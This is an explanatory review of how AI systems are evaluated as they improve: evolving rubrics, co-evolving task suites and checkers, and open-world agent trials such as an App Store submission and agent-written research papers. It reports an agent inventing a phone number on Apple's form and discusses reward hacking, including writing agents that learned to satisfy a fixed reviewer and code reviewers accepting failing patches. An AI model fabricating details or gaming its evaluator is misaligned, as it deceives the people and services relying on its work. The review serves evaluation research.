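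Three annotators examined the criteria that remained after training and found 5% invalid with the frozen checker and 39% without it. On another medical benchmark, the model trained without the checker did worse than it had before training. The reward for agreement can't replace the checker, because the same model writes all the sets and can repeat the same mistake in each. In a blind comparison of answers to 50 medical prompts, people preferred EvoRubric's answer 21 times and the answer from the version with an untrained writer 14 times, a difference that could easily be chance.

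*EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) trains the criteria writer on pairs of answers, one recent and one from earlier in training, on the assumption that the recent one is better. A small frozen judge scores both answers using the writer's criteria, and the writer's reward increases with the recent answer's lead over the earlier one. This needs no human labels, and it teaches the writer to produce criteria that a weak judge can apply. For one mathematics problem, a single criterion containing the expected answer, an area of 144, carried 80% of the weight.

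The assumption is risky in open-ended work. If the model picks up self-praise during training, its recent answers will contain more of it, and a criterion that rewards self-praise will separate them well from the earlier ones. Training would then reinforce the habit it was supposed to correct.

EvoLM averaged 69.3% on twelve benchmarks, compared with 66.7% for a model trained on criteria from GPT-4.1. Most of this lead comes from one programming test, on which EvoLM scored 86.2% and the other model 58.7%. On AlpacaEval, the only open-ended test of the twelve, EvoLM scored lower, 42.2% against 45.5%. The results are therefore much better evidence for EvoLM on tasks with checkable answers than on tasks like the library's leaflet.

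Training the model that writes the criteria doesn't reliably keep them useful, either. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) followed EvoLM's recipe for 1,000 steps and periodically tested the model on the same 100 prompts. Up to step 800, every answer got the same score in 27 to 32% of the groups of answers. By step 1,000, the share had risen to 44%.

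A group of answers can get identical scores because the answers are nearly the same or because the rubric doesn't cover their differences. In the first case, new criteria will find only trivial differences. In the second, better criteria can help. Chen and colleagues measure how similar the answers are in wording and meaning, and train the criteria writer only on groups where different answers got identical scores.

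### Changing criteria, fixed tests

OnlineRubrics and DR Tulu both change the criteria during training but report their gains on fixed rubrics. OnlineRubrics (Rezaei et al.) scores the final models on separate questions using only the human-written criteria, and DR Tulu's four main benchmarks use rubrics that people wrote or checked. If each model were scored on the criteria from its own training, a higher score might only mean that its criteria were easier.

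A fixed rubric can therefore be a good test but a poor training reward, because it becomes less reliable once a model has had thousands of attempts at satisfying it. Li and colleagues found an extreme case with a reward model, which gives each answer a single score without listing criteria. On a standard test of choosing the better answer, it was right 86.4% of the time, compared with 46.0% for the judge using EvoLM's criteria. But the model trained on its scores averaged only 59.7% on the twelve benchmarks, the worst result in the comparison. Accuracy on existing answers is weak evidence that a reward will stay reliable when a model is trained to increase it.

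Fixed tests may also understate the benefit of the new criteria. If o3-mini finds a real fault that the rubric's human writers missed, the model gets no credit for correcting it. The gains on human-written criteria are then a side effect, and the main benefit goes unmeasured. To measure it, evaluators could show people pairs of answers, one from each training method, without saying which is which, and ask what is wrong with each. The fixed rubric would still be needed to compare the models, but these comments could show whether training had removed faults that the rubric doesn't mention.

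## Test suites whose tasks and checks change together

OnlineRubrics and DR Tulu could change their criteria during training because fixed tests were kept out of it. But fixed tests become less informative as agents improve. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Dong (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scores 83.4% on OSWorld, a 2024 benchmark for agents that operate ordinary desktop programs. Dong gets more information from this kind of task by dividing about 300 tasks into more than 2,800 subgoals and checking each one.

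Another option is to replace the tasks with harder ones, which usually means replacing the checks too. A lower score may then reflect harder tasks or faulty checks. Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 runs that five existing benchmarks had marked as failures. In 10.7% of them the checker had rejected a valid result, and in another 4.7% the task was broken. A system that writes new tasks and checks every round has many more chances to make these mistakes.

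### How CUA-SEE writes a harder task

*Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes CUA-SEE, a system that changes tasks and their checks together. It starts from 100 OSWorld tasks in eight programs, including the Chrome browser and the LibreOffice spreadsheet, and rewrites each task once per round for four rounds.

In each round, three different agents attempt every task. CUA-SEE sets aside runs in which the computer or the set-up failed, then compares the rest. If all the agents passed, the next version of the task can be much harder. If they failed for unclear reasons, making the task harder would make the results more confusing. Comparing several agents also keeps the suite from being built around one agent's quirks.

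To find what the tasks leave untested, the system keeps a register of the software operations that tasks have already used and rates how much each task relies on each of seven abilities, on a scale from 0 to 5. One of these abilities is handling many items consistently, for which a task with a single item is rated 0 and a task with more than twelve is rated 5.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then proposes descendants of the task. A descendant must keep the original's central demand and either require more of the agent or use a new operation. It must also have one final state that a program can recognise. Agents get 50 steps, such as clicks and keystrokes, and CUA-SEE rejects any proposal expected to need more than 85% of them.

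In a second mode, CUA-SEE writes tasks to find the limits of one agent. Kimi K2.6 had mastered a replacement task in the code editor VS Code, so CUA-SEE turned it into a test of consistency over many items. Gemini 3.5 Flash had done well on a task in the image editor GIMP, and the task derived from it tested only one skill, setting an exact opacity. CUA-SEE makes the next task harder after a clear pass and easier after a clear failure.

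### Why a new task needs new checks

Suppose every agent passes a task that requires sorting a spreadsheet of the library's loans by due date and saving it as `loans.xlsx`. The descendant task requires the same sorting, but the agent must also colour the overdue loans red and save the result as `overdue.xlsx`, leaving the original file unchanged. The old checks would fail every correct result because they require the old file name. Even with the name corrected, they would pass an agent that coloured nothing.

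CUA-SEE goes through the old checks one at a time and decides what to do with each, then adds whatever is missing. For this task, the result might be:

| Check | Decision |
|---|---|
| The rows are in order of due date | Keep |
| The file has the right name | Modify, to expect `overdue.xlsx` |
| Every overdue loan is red, and no other loan is | Add |
| The original file is unchanged | Add |

It would also remove any check for a requirement that the new task had dropped. Every requirement needs a check, or an explicit note that the system can't observe it. Weak evidence, such as the mere existence of a file, doesn't count.

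The checks themselves are then tested. They must fail on the computer's state before the task and pass on its state after the task is complete, and each check must reject a deliberately wrong result. One agent produces the completed state. A second agent, which writes the checks, examines that state without seeing how it was produced, and the two agents criticise each other's work. *CUA-Gym*, by Wang, Lu and colleagues, uses a similar separation when generating training tasks, so that the checks have to follow from the meaning of the task and can't be worked out backwards from one solution.

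Writing the check can expose a badly defined task. In the spreadsheet example, the first agent might colour a loan that is due today, while the check counts only earlier dates as overdue. Both readings are reasonable, so the fault is in the task, which should specify one. Someone reading the request could easily miss the ambiguity, because it matters only when a program has to classify each row. But GPT-5.5 acts as both agents in CUA-SEE, so they may share an assumption and miss it too.

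### Harder tasks or lower scores

Wang, Tong and colleagues ran five agents on the original tasks and on all four later versions. These are the averages over the five agents, with the number of different operations that the tasks used:

| | Original | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 77.6 | 60.6 | 59.7 | 54.0 | 47.5 |
| Tasks passed in full | 77.6% | 35.8% | 31.8% | 23.0% | 16.4% |
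| Steps used, out of 50 | 19.5 | 27.4 | 32.7 | 37.4 | 39.3 |
| Operations used | 127 | 235 | 311 | 391 | 464 |

The agents didn't change, so the scores must have fallen because the suite changed. The first drop is hard to interpret because the original tasks used OSWorld's checks and the later ones used CUA-SEE's. After that, the scoring method stayed the same, and the average score still fell by 13 points.

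Two of the five agents, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.5, had no part in deciding how the tasks should change. They lost 12.7 points on average between rounds 1 and 4, compared with 13.4 for the other three. The new tasks therefore seem harder in general, not just targeted at the other three agents' weaknesses. However, GPT-5.5 isn't a fully independent test because it wrote the tasks.

Part of the fall may come from the step limit. By round 4, Qwen was using 47.1 of its 50 steps on average, so most of its runs must have ended close to the limit. An agent that would have finished at step 60 gets the same mark as one that was stuck.

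The harder suite also separates the agents less well overall. Their scores ranged from 68 to 89 on the original tasks and from 44 to 54 in round 4, and only one pair of adjacent agents swapped ranks. Wang and colleagues report that the tasks became more informative, as measured by $4p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agents' average score on a task. This measure is highest when $p$ is one half, so a task on which every agent earns half the points gets the maximum even though it doesn't separate them at all. The new suite does show large reversals within single programs, of 20 to 37 points, but with 100 tasks spread over eight programs, some of these may be due to chance.

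The gain in breadth is clearer. The tasks used 3.65 times as many operations in round 4 as at the start, and their coverage of the feature categories in CUA-SEE's catalogue of software rose from 12.9% to 27.5%. The rounds added 113, 101, 80 and 66 new operations, so the search was slowing but far from finished. The catalogue never changes, and the coverage figures don't account for features it omits.

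To test the checks, the researchers judged 400 of Kimi's runs by hand, but none of the other four agents' runs. They agreed with the checks on 84.0% of the runs, and agreement rose from 81% to 89% over the four rounds. This rise may have occurred because Kimi failed more often, since two judges who both fail most runs will often agree by chance. In the main results, Kimi's pass rate fell from 41% to 19%. If it fell as much in the hand-judged runs, agreement by chance alone would have risen from about 52% to 69%. The checks may therefore have been about as good in the last round as in the first, which suggests that worse checks didn't cause the falling scores.

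The checks also covered only 92.5% of the requirements that CUA-SEE identified across 962 tasks. The system couldn't read most of the others from a program's internal state, as in the email program Thunderbird. An agent could therefore fail to meet an unchecked requirement and still get full marks.

### Freezing the evaluator between revisions

CUA-SEE changes the tests but not the agents. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) change both the agents and their evaluators in the same search. The title refers to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species have to keep adapting because their competitors do, and to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement.

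Their system relies on testing rather than proof. A "meta-agent" edits the code of both the agents that do a job, such as writing papers, and the evaluators that judge the results. The system keeps a growing collection of versions, tests them, and develops the promising ones further.

If an evaluator could change at any moment, two agents' scores might come from different evaluators, and comparing them would be like comparing the library's spring and autumn leaflets. The search is therefore divided into periods, and the evaluator stays frozen within each one. At the end of a period:

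1. The current evaluator and its challengers are compared on a fixed set of examples with known answers, called the anchor. For paper reviewers, these are real papers with their accept or reject decisions.
2. Each gets a cautious score, which is the accuracy that it probably exceeds (with 95% probability). An evaluator that was right on 9 of 10 examples scores about 64%, and one that was right on 80 of 100 scores about 73%, so the better-tested one wins.
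3. The highest score wins, and a tie keeps the current evaluator.
4. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator. Other evidence, such as the results of running code, stays.

The system rescores an old agent only if the search returns to it, and the gap between possible replacements doubles each time. This keeps the total number of rescorings to at most twice the number of evaluations in the search. Rescoring everything after each evaluation would make the total grow with the square of that number.

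Deleting the old scores matters. In a control run that kept them, a new evaluator hardly changed the agents' ranking.

The rule also limits how much worse an evaluator can get. Let $Q$ be an evaluator's true accuracy on the whole anchor and $b$ the system's estimate of it, which is wrong by at most $\eta$. The new evaluator has the highest estimate, so

$$Q(\text{new}) \ge b(\text{new}) - \eta \ge b(\text{old}) - \eta \ge Q(\text{old}) - 2\eta$$

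If the estimates are within 3 points of the truth, for example, a replacement can lower accuracy on the anchor by at most 6 points. The guarantee doesn't cover work that differs from the anchor's examples, and it doesn't make agents' scores comparable across periods. An agent that scores 60% under one evaluator and 50% under the next may still have improved.

### What the Red Queen experiments found

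The experiments give a good reason to replace evaluators. When the paper reviewer stayed fixed, the writing agent learned to satisfy it completely. The reviewer accepted all 75 papers used to check progress, so it could no longer tell better papers from worse ones.

In the main comparison, four automatic reviewers judged 100 papers from each writing agent. They accepted 21.8% of the papers from a search with a fixed reviewer and 38.8% of those from the Red Queen search, at about the same cost. One reviewer came from the Red Queen search, but the other three also accepted more of its papers. However, all the reviewers and writers ran on GPT-5.5, and no person read the papers, so the writers could have become better at producing whatever GPT-5.5 tends to accept.

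Iacob and colleagues found and corrected one such bias. The reviewer from the fixed search accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human ones. To correct this, each replacement reviewer in the Red Queen search earned part of its score by rejecting AI-written papers that its predecessor had accepted. The final reviewer accepted 32% of the human papers and about 30% of the AI-written ones. Equal rates are fair only if the two groups are equally good, which nobody checked. The correction also lowered accuracy on the human papers from 84% to 80%, compared with 88% for the reviewer from the fixed search.

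For programming, the system added an AI code reviewer to ordinary tests. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the Red Queen agent passed 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), only two more than the agent from the search without an evolving reviewer (75.0%).

The system replaced the code reviewer eleven times, and the anchor score generally rose. But each of the first ten replacements accepted at least 80% of the patches that failed the tests. One of them raised the anchor score from 0.22 to 0.36 and still accepted 92% of the failing patches. The last reviewer accepted only 21% of the failing patches, but also only 35% of the passing ones, so much of its improvement came from being stricter with all patches.

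The search produced its best coding agent before this last reviewer appeared. The earlier reviewers approved nearly everything, so their verdicts can hardly explain that agent's success. If the two-task lead is real, it is more likely that work on the reviewer also improved the coder. In 83% of the accepted code changes, the meta-agent edited code that the two shared or changed both.

An experiment with mathematical proofs did somewhat better at isolating the effect of replacing evaluators. The full system's grader gave the same mark as human graders on 67.3% of 548 proofs. In a control run, one fixed evaluator guided the whole search, though the grader could still improve, and the resulting grader agreed with humans on 65.7%. The uncertainty is about ten points either way, so replacing evaluators may have added nothing here.

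In one experiment, the tasks changed while the evaluator stayed the same. Agents designed rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and the system put larger obstacles in the robot's path as the search went on. The final test was jumping, which had not been part of the search. All five searches with obstacles produced a robot that could jump, compared with three of five without them. The result is encouraging, but five searches are too few to rule out luck.

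### Changing the tasks or only the diagnosis

*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) describes AC/DC, a system in which the models and the tasks change together. AC/DC makes new language models by merging existing ones that share the same origin. A separate, fixed model writes the tasks, their answers and their scoring programs. It makes a task harder if most of the current models pass it and easier if most fail.

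AC/DC discards any new task that none of the models can solve. This removes many broken tasks, but also valid ones that are too hard for now, so the suite can't become much harder than what the models can already solve. CUA-SEE can keep a task that every agent fails, because the task's checks have already accepted a completed version. That proves a correct result exists, though not that an agent can reach it in 50 steps.

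Dai and colleagues tested the evolved groups of eight models on established benchmarks that the search never used. They counted a question as solved if any model in the group answered it correctly. By this measure, the groups beat a single larger model by 10.2 points, but the larger model had only one try. Against one ordinary model given eight tries, which is a fairer comparison, the groups led by 2.0 points. When a simple method was used to choose one of the eight answers, the groups led the ordinary model by about one point and were slightly behind the larger model.

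The more relevant comparison is with models evolved on a fixed set of generated tasks. Models evolved on changing tasks solved 3.6 percentage points more of the benchmark questions. Since those benchmarks did not influence the tasks, this is fairly good evidence that the models gained more than skill at AC/DC's own tests.

*When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes RuHarness, a system that improves the software around a language model. The tasks and their scoring stay fixed, and only the criteria for diagnosing failures change. In office tasks, for example, an early criterion was that the agent must run the scripts it writes. Later criteria covered whether the agent had investigated error messages and whether the output file existed under the right name.

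A judge model applies these criteria without knowing whether the agent succeeded. The ten most useful criteria then guide changes to the software, and RuHarness keeps a change only if it raises the ordinary task score on a separate set of tasks by more than five points. The table gives average scores with one of the two models they used:

| Criteria used for diagnosis | Tasks used for improvement | Held-out tasks |
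|---|---|---|
| None, original agent | 54.6 | 44.2 |
| None, software improved from task results | 57.1 | 45.8 |
| First set, kept fixed | 56.5 | 44.4 |
| Changing criteria | 62.4 | 53.7 |

With fixed criteria, the agent improved a little on practised tasks but hardly at all on new ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the old criteria, which they say kept directing attention to problems the agent had already overcome. By the later rounds, the fixed criteria did match far fewer of the agent's current failures.

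RuHarness also partly addresses the problem of retired criteria in training. When a failure stops appearing, RuHarness makes its criterion dormant and restores it if the failure returns within a few rounds. Otherwise, it removes the criterion permanently.

### Can both change without either getting better?

An agent and its evaluator could come to share a taste for long papers or confident claims. The agent's scores would rise and the evaluator would seem to be keeping up, while the work got no better. To detect this, a researcher needs evidence that neither of them can influence. The four studies use different kinds:

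| System | Outside anchor | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| CUA-SEE | The original tasks, and human judgements of one agent's runs | Wrong verdicts on other agents |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Labelled papers, proofs and patches, and held-out programming tests | Faults in new work that the labelled examples don't contain |
| AC/DC | Benchmarks kept out of the search, and a human review of 47 generated tasks | Skills that the benchmarks don't test |
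| RuHarness | Held-out tasks with the usual scoring | Requirements that the scoring omits |

For agents, the untouched tests in AC/DC and RuHarness are reasonably good evidence against this worry, because scores on them would have had little reason to rise if the criteria had only drifted along with the agents. The evidence is weakest for the papers written by the Red Queen system. Its reviewers are anchored to human decisions on human papers, but its writers have no similar check.

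The evidence for the suites is weaker. Reviewers in the AC/DC study found 97.8% of the generated tasks correct and 68.9% unlike those in standard benchmarks, but this doesn't show that later tasks were better than earlier ones. CUA-SEE's tasks clearly became broader, but its five agents didn't improve during the study, so we don't know whether the new suite would reveal a better agent sooner than the old suite would.

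A direct test is to run an early agent and a later one on both the early and late suites. If the later agent does better on both, it has probably improved. If it does better only on the late suite, either that suite measures something new or the agent and suite have changed together without the agent improving, and people would have to look at the results to tell which. This takes more effort than rescoring old work on a common list, because the agents have to attempt new tasks.

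*Computer Agent Arena* collected 2,201 votes from people comparing 12 computer-use agents, and the resulting ranking differed markedly from those of fixed benchmarks. Among agents that completed about the same amount of work, people preferred those that interacted with them and corrected their own mistakes. An agent could improve in both respects without raising its OSWorld score, so old benchmarks alone are not enough to evaluate it.

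A fixed anchor has a similar limit. In an earlier article about their system, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge that it "pins the evaluation to whatever that ground truth can already measure". For example, the DeepSWE reviewers' anchor consisted of patches by three other models, and a better score on those patches was weak evidence of how a reviewer would treat the new agent's work. Before each replacement, people or reliable tests could label a sample of the current agents' output, and a challenger would have to do well on both that sample and the old anchor. The old examples would still have to stay unchanged so that successive evaluators could be compared on them.

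## Real-world trials whose failures are identified afterwards

CUA-SEE and the Red Queen system need a program or labelled examples to check whether a result is right. Some tasks have neither, such as getting an app through Apple's review or answering a research question with no published answer. Evaluators can still let an agent attempt such a task once or twice, then read closely what it did and work out what went wrong.

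Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, call this open-world evaluation. The agent typically works among real users and services on a task that would take a person days or weeks. There are only a few tasks, and people may help when something irrelevant to the test blocks the agent. The findings come mainly from reading the logs, which record the agent's actions and reasoning. A trial doesn't need all these features. Anthropic had Claude agents write a C compiler (a program that turns C code into a form a computer can run) in a closed environment. Kapoor and colleagues still count it, because it was one long task that people assessed in detail.

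They argue that benchmark scores can be too high or too low. If a task is specified precisely enough for automatic grading, developers can train a model on similar tasks, so scores can rise faster than real ability. But an agent may also fail because it meets a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps programs out of websites. A person can solve the puzzle for the agent in one trial but not in hundreds. Open-world trials are therefore best for showing what an agent can do under favourable conditions, and poor for ranking agents.

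### An app in Apple's store

Kapoor and colleagues run a series of such trials called CRUX. In the first, an agent (Claude Opus 4.6 in the open-source harness OpenClaw) had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The researchers kept the programming easy because they wanted to know whether the agent could handle everything else, including security certificates, a public privacy policy and Apple's forms.

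The trial succeeded if the app reached the store. The researchers also counted how often a person had to step in, and separated unavoidable help from help the agent should not have needed. Apple requires a person for some steps, such as setting up a developer account. The agent could ask for help at any time, and the researchers told it that help with obstacles like CAPTCHAs would not count against it.

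In about 45 minutes, the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in the forms and submitted the app. Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a crash in OpenClaw. The other time, the agent couldn't find login details it had received earlier. After a team member suggested reusing them, it found a stored key in the expected place and continued.

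The agent's other error showed up only in the logs. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up, using a number reserved for fiction. Neither of the measures set beforehand could detect this, though asking for a number might have counted against the agent. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that they may have encouraged the invention by telling the agent they would judge it on avoidable requests for help.

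Evaluators can fairly add a criterion against invented details after the trial, because anyone who fills in a contact form should know that the number has to be real. The app still counts as published, but the agent's conduct looks worse. The next trial can include a fixed check that compares the personal details the agent submits with those it received.

The logs also show that building and submitting the app accounted for only $25 of the roughly $1,000 cost. Nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied, which the harness did every five minutes. Partway through, without being told to, the agent handed these checks to subagents (helpers that it starts for smaller jobs) and shortened its memory files. The running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. Checking less often would remove most of the expense, so someone who saw only the total could wrongly conclude that agents are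 too expensive for flooding the store with spam. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before they published.

The app's sound switch does nothing, and its screenshots in the store have formatting errors, so Apple's approval was weak evidence of quality. Passing the tests was similarly weak evidence of quality for the code that METR's maintainers reviewed. Apple raised no substantive objections, so the trial couldn't show how the agent would respond to a rejection.

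### Two unpublished research questions

Research papers have no test of success as clear as whether an app is published in the App Store. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore relied on reviewers who already knew the questions well. The study used two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. An agent received the central question of each paper, and one of that paper's authors then reviewed the agent's answer as if it were a conference submission.

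Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the findings, and the reviewer has spent months on the question. Ordinary peer review is less dependable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that rerunning the review would reject about half of the accepted papers.

One question was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the model's parameters. The other was how to raise an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the right answers.

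The researchers gave each question to Claude Opus 4.8, again in OpenClaw, with $3,000 for model use, rented processors for experiments and full web access. The agents had five days, which the researchers later extended to six. The agents could get reviews of their drafts from outside AI tools and from a subagent that saw only the finished paper.

Both reviewers rejected the results. On a scale from 1 to 6, David Africa gave the personality paper 2 and Viet Nguyen gave the alarm paper 1. Africa called the experiments "bizarre" and thought the agent had chosen its methods after the fact. Nguyen objected that the agent had concluded that no signal from inside the model could work after trying a few that didn't. Both found the writing hard to follow, although the researchers had already asked the agents for a more readable version.

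The agents did much better at engineering. They repaired faults on rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code that reproduced their results. The literature searches impressed both reviewers, who said the agents' first ideas resembled their own early ones. The agents also gave up attractive claims when experiments contradicted them.

Before the runs, twelve collaborators predicted what would happen. Seven thought a failure would most likely come from poor creativity or judgment, which fits the reviews. But nine expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve, and seven expected it to report its results selectively. The agents resolved all but one of the technical problems, and in their logs they tended to retreat to negative results rather than exaggerate. A checklist based on these predictions would have included some faults that didn't occur, and "poor judgment"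 would have been too vague to check.

### From a log to a failure mode

A log records actions without marking any of them as failures. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs, partly with the help of AI, and grouped what they found into five failure modes:

| Failure mode | Evidence from the two main runs |
|---|---|
| Poor judgment of what is publishable | The agents rejected promising ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data |
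| Uncreative responses to problems | They answered serious criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats |
| Ineffective backtracking | The alarm agent dropped six approaches within 14 hours and never made a fresh start |
| Poor awareness of resources | Both agents left more than half of their money for model use unspent |
| Instruction drift | Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, and only one agent used its paid review |

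Naming a failure mode often involves a guess about its cause. Some of the study's coauthors thought the uncreative responses showed that the agents had become locked into an early belief, while others blamed short-sightedness. Kirgis and colleagues chose a name that describes what the task required. This is sensible because it is easier to tell from the logs what the agents did than why they did it. The cause still matters to a developer, because handing the problem to a fresh copy might help if the agent is locked into a belief but would do little if the agent can't think of anything better.

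How many runs count as "reward hacking" depends on how the term is defined. The study found no significant reward hacking, which it defined as deceiving a reviewer into giving a high score to an unsupported claim. Some collaborators thought that settling early for a negative result was similar. Under their broader definition, at least the alarm run might have counted.

The five categories also overlap. The alarm agent abandoned its approaches early and then argued that no alarm of the required kind could work. This behaviour is evidence of poor judgment, an uncreative response and ineffective backtracking. Another reader might have divided the same behaviour into more or fewer categories, so the descriptions of the categories are more informative than their number.

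An evaluator who wants to report a frequency must also decide what to count. At least twice in the App Store trial, the agent lacked a detail it needed. It asked for help with the login and invented the phone number. The evaluator could correctly report this as one invention in ten days, which sounds negligible, or as one in two known occasions, which sounds alarming. To find the total number of occasions, someone has to reread the whole log, including the parts where nothing went wrong, and look for every time the agent lacked a detail it needed.

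Some of these failures are easy to check automatically once they are defined. A program can count pages, compare spending with the budget and verify that the agent used its paid review, but whether the agent responded creatively to criticism is harder to check this way.

### The check with a second system

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, to find out whether OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 had caused the earlier failures. They kept the time and the budget for model use the same. The agent again contributed nothing new, ran experiments that were too small and reported a negative result. Its paper had badly formatted figures and no appendices. However, it found and used a dataset in which the data had really changed, which was an improvement on the earlier alarm agent's reliance on mostly artificial changes.

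GPT-5.6 Sol also mismanaged its budget, but by spending too quickly: it used the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. The study treats this as the same failure mode as the original one, which was leaving most of the money unspent. Both are poor planning, but defining the failure that broadly makes it easy to reproduce. The Codex set-up also largely prevented the original failure by restarting the agent whenever it stopped with time and money left.

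If the researchers had first defined the failure as "leaves more than half the budget unspent", the second system would not have shown that failure. For a stricter test, they could write down the definitions before the new run and ask someone who hasn't seen the earlier results to apply them.

The evidence that agents commit to an approach too early is stronger. The researchers had noticed this in two pilot runs, so they told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough. In the main run, the personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The failure recurred despite the instruction, although the model and the two questions were the same as in the pilots.

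### What evaluators can settle beforehand

Even when evaluators can't list the criteria, they can decide what the trial is supposed to measure. Kapoor and colleagues trace much of the argument over Anthropic's C compiler to uncertainty about what the project was supposed to test. It showed that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-specified program, but it was much weaker evidence that they can produce a compiler good enough for ordinary use. People who had different tests in mind judged the same compiler very differently.

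Evaluators can also specify which kinds of help they will allow and record each intervention, though some decisions will still require judgment. Kapoor and colleagues classed the OpenClaw crash as an infrastructure fault, but acknowledged that this was a judgment call. In the research study, the team repaired a fault in OpenClaw, then extended the deadline and requested the clearer rewrite after seeing the drafts. The extra time and the rewrite favoured the agents, so neither can explain why the papers were rejected. But if a reviewer had accepted one of the papers, it would have been much harder to tell how much credit the agent deserved.

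Evaluators can easily set a budget in advance, and they should report the final cost beside the result. Practice runs also help, because they expose faults in the set-up before they can affect the real trial. Kapoor and colleagues also recommend having a second agent watch for problems during the trial. Such a monitor might have caught the invented phone number before Apple received it.

Publishing the logs lets other people challenge the identified failure modes and look for new ones, though they can't repeat the trial exactly because websites and review procedures change. Logs can't always be published. Kirgis and colleagues withheld the detailed logs of one run because the original paper was still unpublished.

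### How much a few trials can show

The published app shows that an agent can do the task, but not that it usually would. An agent that succeeds only 20% of the time could still succeed on its one attempt. Two rejections are also weak evidence of how often an agent fails. If half of an agent's papers were good enough, two in a row would still be rejected a quarter of the time. The very low scores make such a high success rate less likely here, but there were only two questions, and both required original ideas.

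A study this small can easily miss uncommon failures. The research team had five runs: two pilots, two main runs and the check with Codex. A failure that affects one run in ten would be absent from all five 59% of the time. People reading the logs can also miss a failure that did occur, since the logs of long tasks can reach hundreds of millions of tokens.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in their own way. One of them, Africa, complained that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", though this was a side comment that Africa would have left out of a formal review. An agent that took a good but different approach could have drawn the same complaint.

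Kirgis and colleagues reply that the papers were unambiguously poor, and they invite other experts to judge the material they released. Much of the criticism holds up even if one doesn't trust the reviewers' tastes. Whether a paper met the page limit is a matter of fact. The alarm's detection score fell from 0.76 on artificial changes to 0.60 on real ones (0.5 is no better than guessing). AI reviewers, which had no competing paper of their own, raised many of the same objections.

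The categories may also reflect what the researchers expected to find. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence, and the researchers acknowledge that this could have influenced how they designed the trial and interpreted the logs. They respond that no such trial can be free of bias, that they published the collaborators' predictions and disagreements, and that researchers with other views should run their own trials. Until someone does, the categories remain one group's plausible interpretation.

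Another objection is that the agents had too little time, since the human authors had worked for much longer. Kirgis and colleagues point out that neither main run used all its resources and that the reviewers criticised the choice of experiments more than the number. This is persuasive for Opus 4.8 but less so for GPT-5.6 Sol, because according to the study, Sol's experiments were small partly because it ran out of money. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report that they had failed, which may have pushed the alarm agent towards its negative conclusion.

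Evidence on whether newer models behave differently is mixed. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. But in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments for eight research tasks and used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts. Choosing experiments for a given problem may therefore no longer be a weakness. These results don't show whether newer models can tell when a research question has been answered well enough to publish.

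### Could models replace the expert reviewers?

The research study covered only two papers, mainly because each expert review takes a specialist days. The AI reviewers were much faster and found many of the same faults. For example, Africa wrote that the agent's chosen traits "appear hand-picked", and the agent's own reviewing subagent also called them hand-picked.

The AI reviews were worse at showing which faults mattered. They listed the most serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. The subagents never recommended acceptance, so they were stricter than the evaluators that excused faults in software. However, they mostly returned a "weak reject" for work that the experts rejected outright. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports.

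Since neither paper deserved acceptance, a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times. A better test would include some good papers written by humans, as METR did with human-written patches.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models' judgment on more cases. Ten AI safety researchers scored research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Four people scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. A model has to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred.

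The best of 19 models, Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimated human performance from the scores of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. These scores agreed with the preferred choice 77% of the time. For 50 of the pairs, one such researcher had scored both proposals, and those scores agreed with the preferred choice 83% of the time.

Fable 5's lead over the other models may be partly luck. If 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60% on average. But there are some signs of real ability, since Fable 5 scored only 48% when it used little reasoning and 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If the 69% and its overall score of 60% come from the same setting, it must have been right on only about four of the other 18 pairs. On such pairs, models tended to reward the proposal that answered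 the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this.

Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though both came out after Fable 5 and were among the leaders on general tests of agents.

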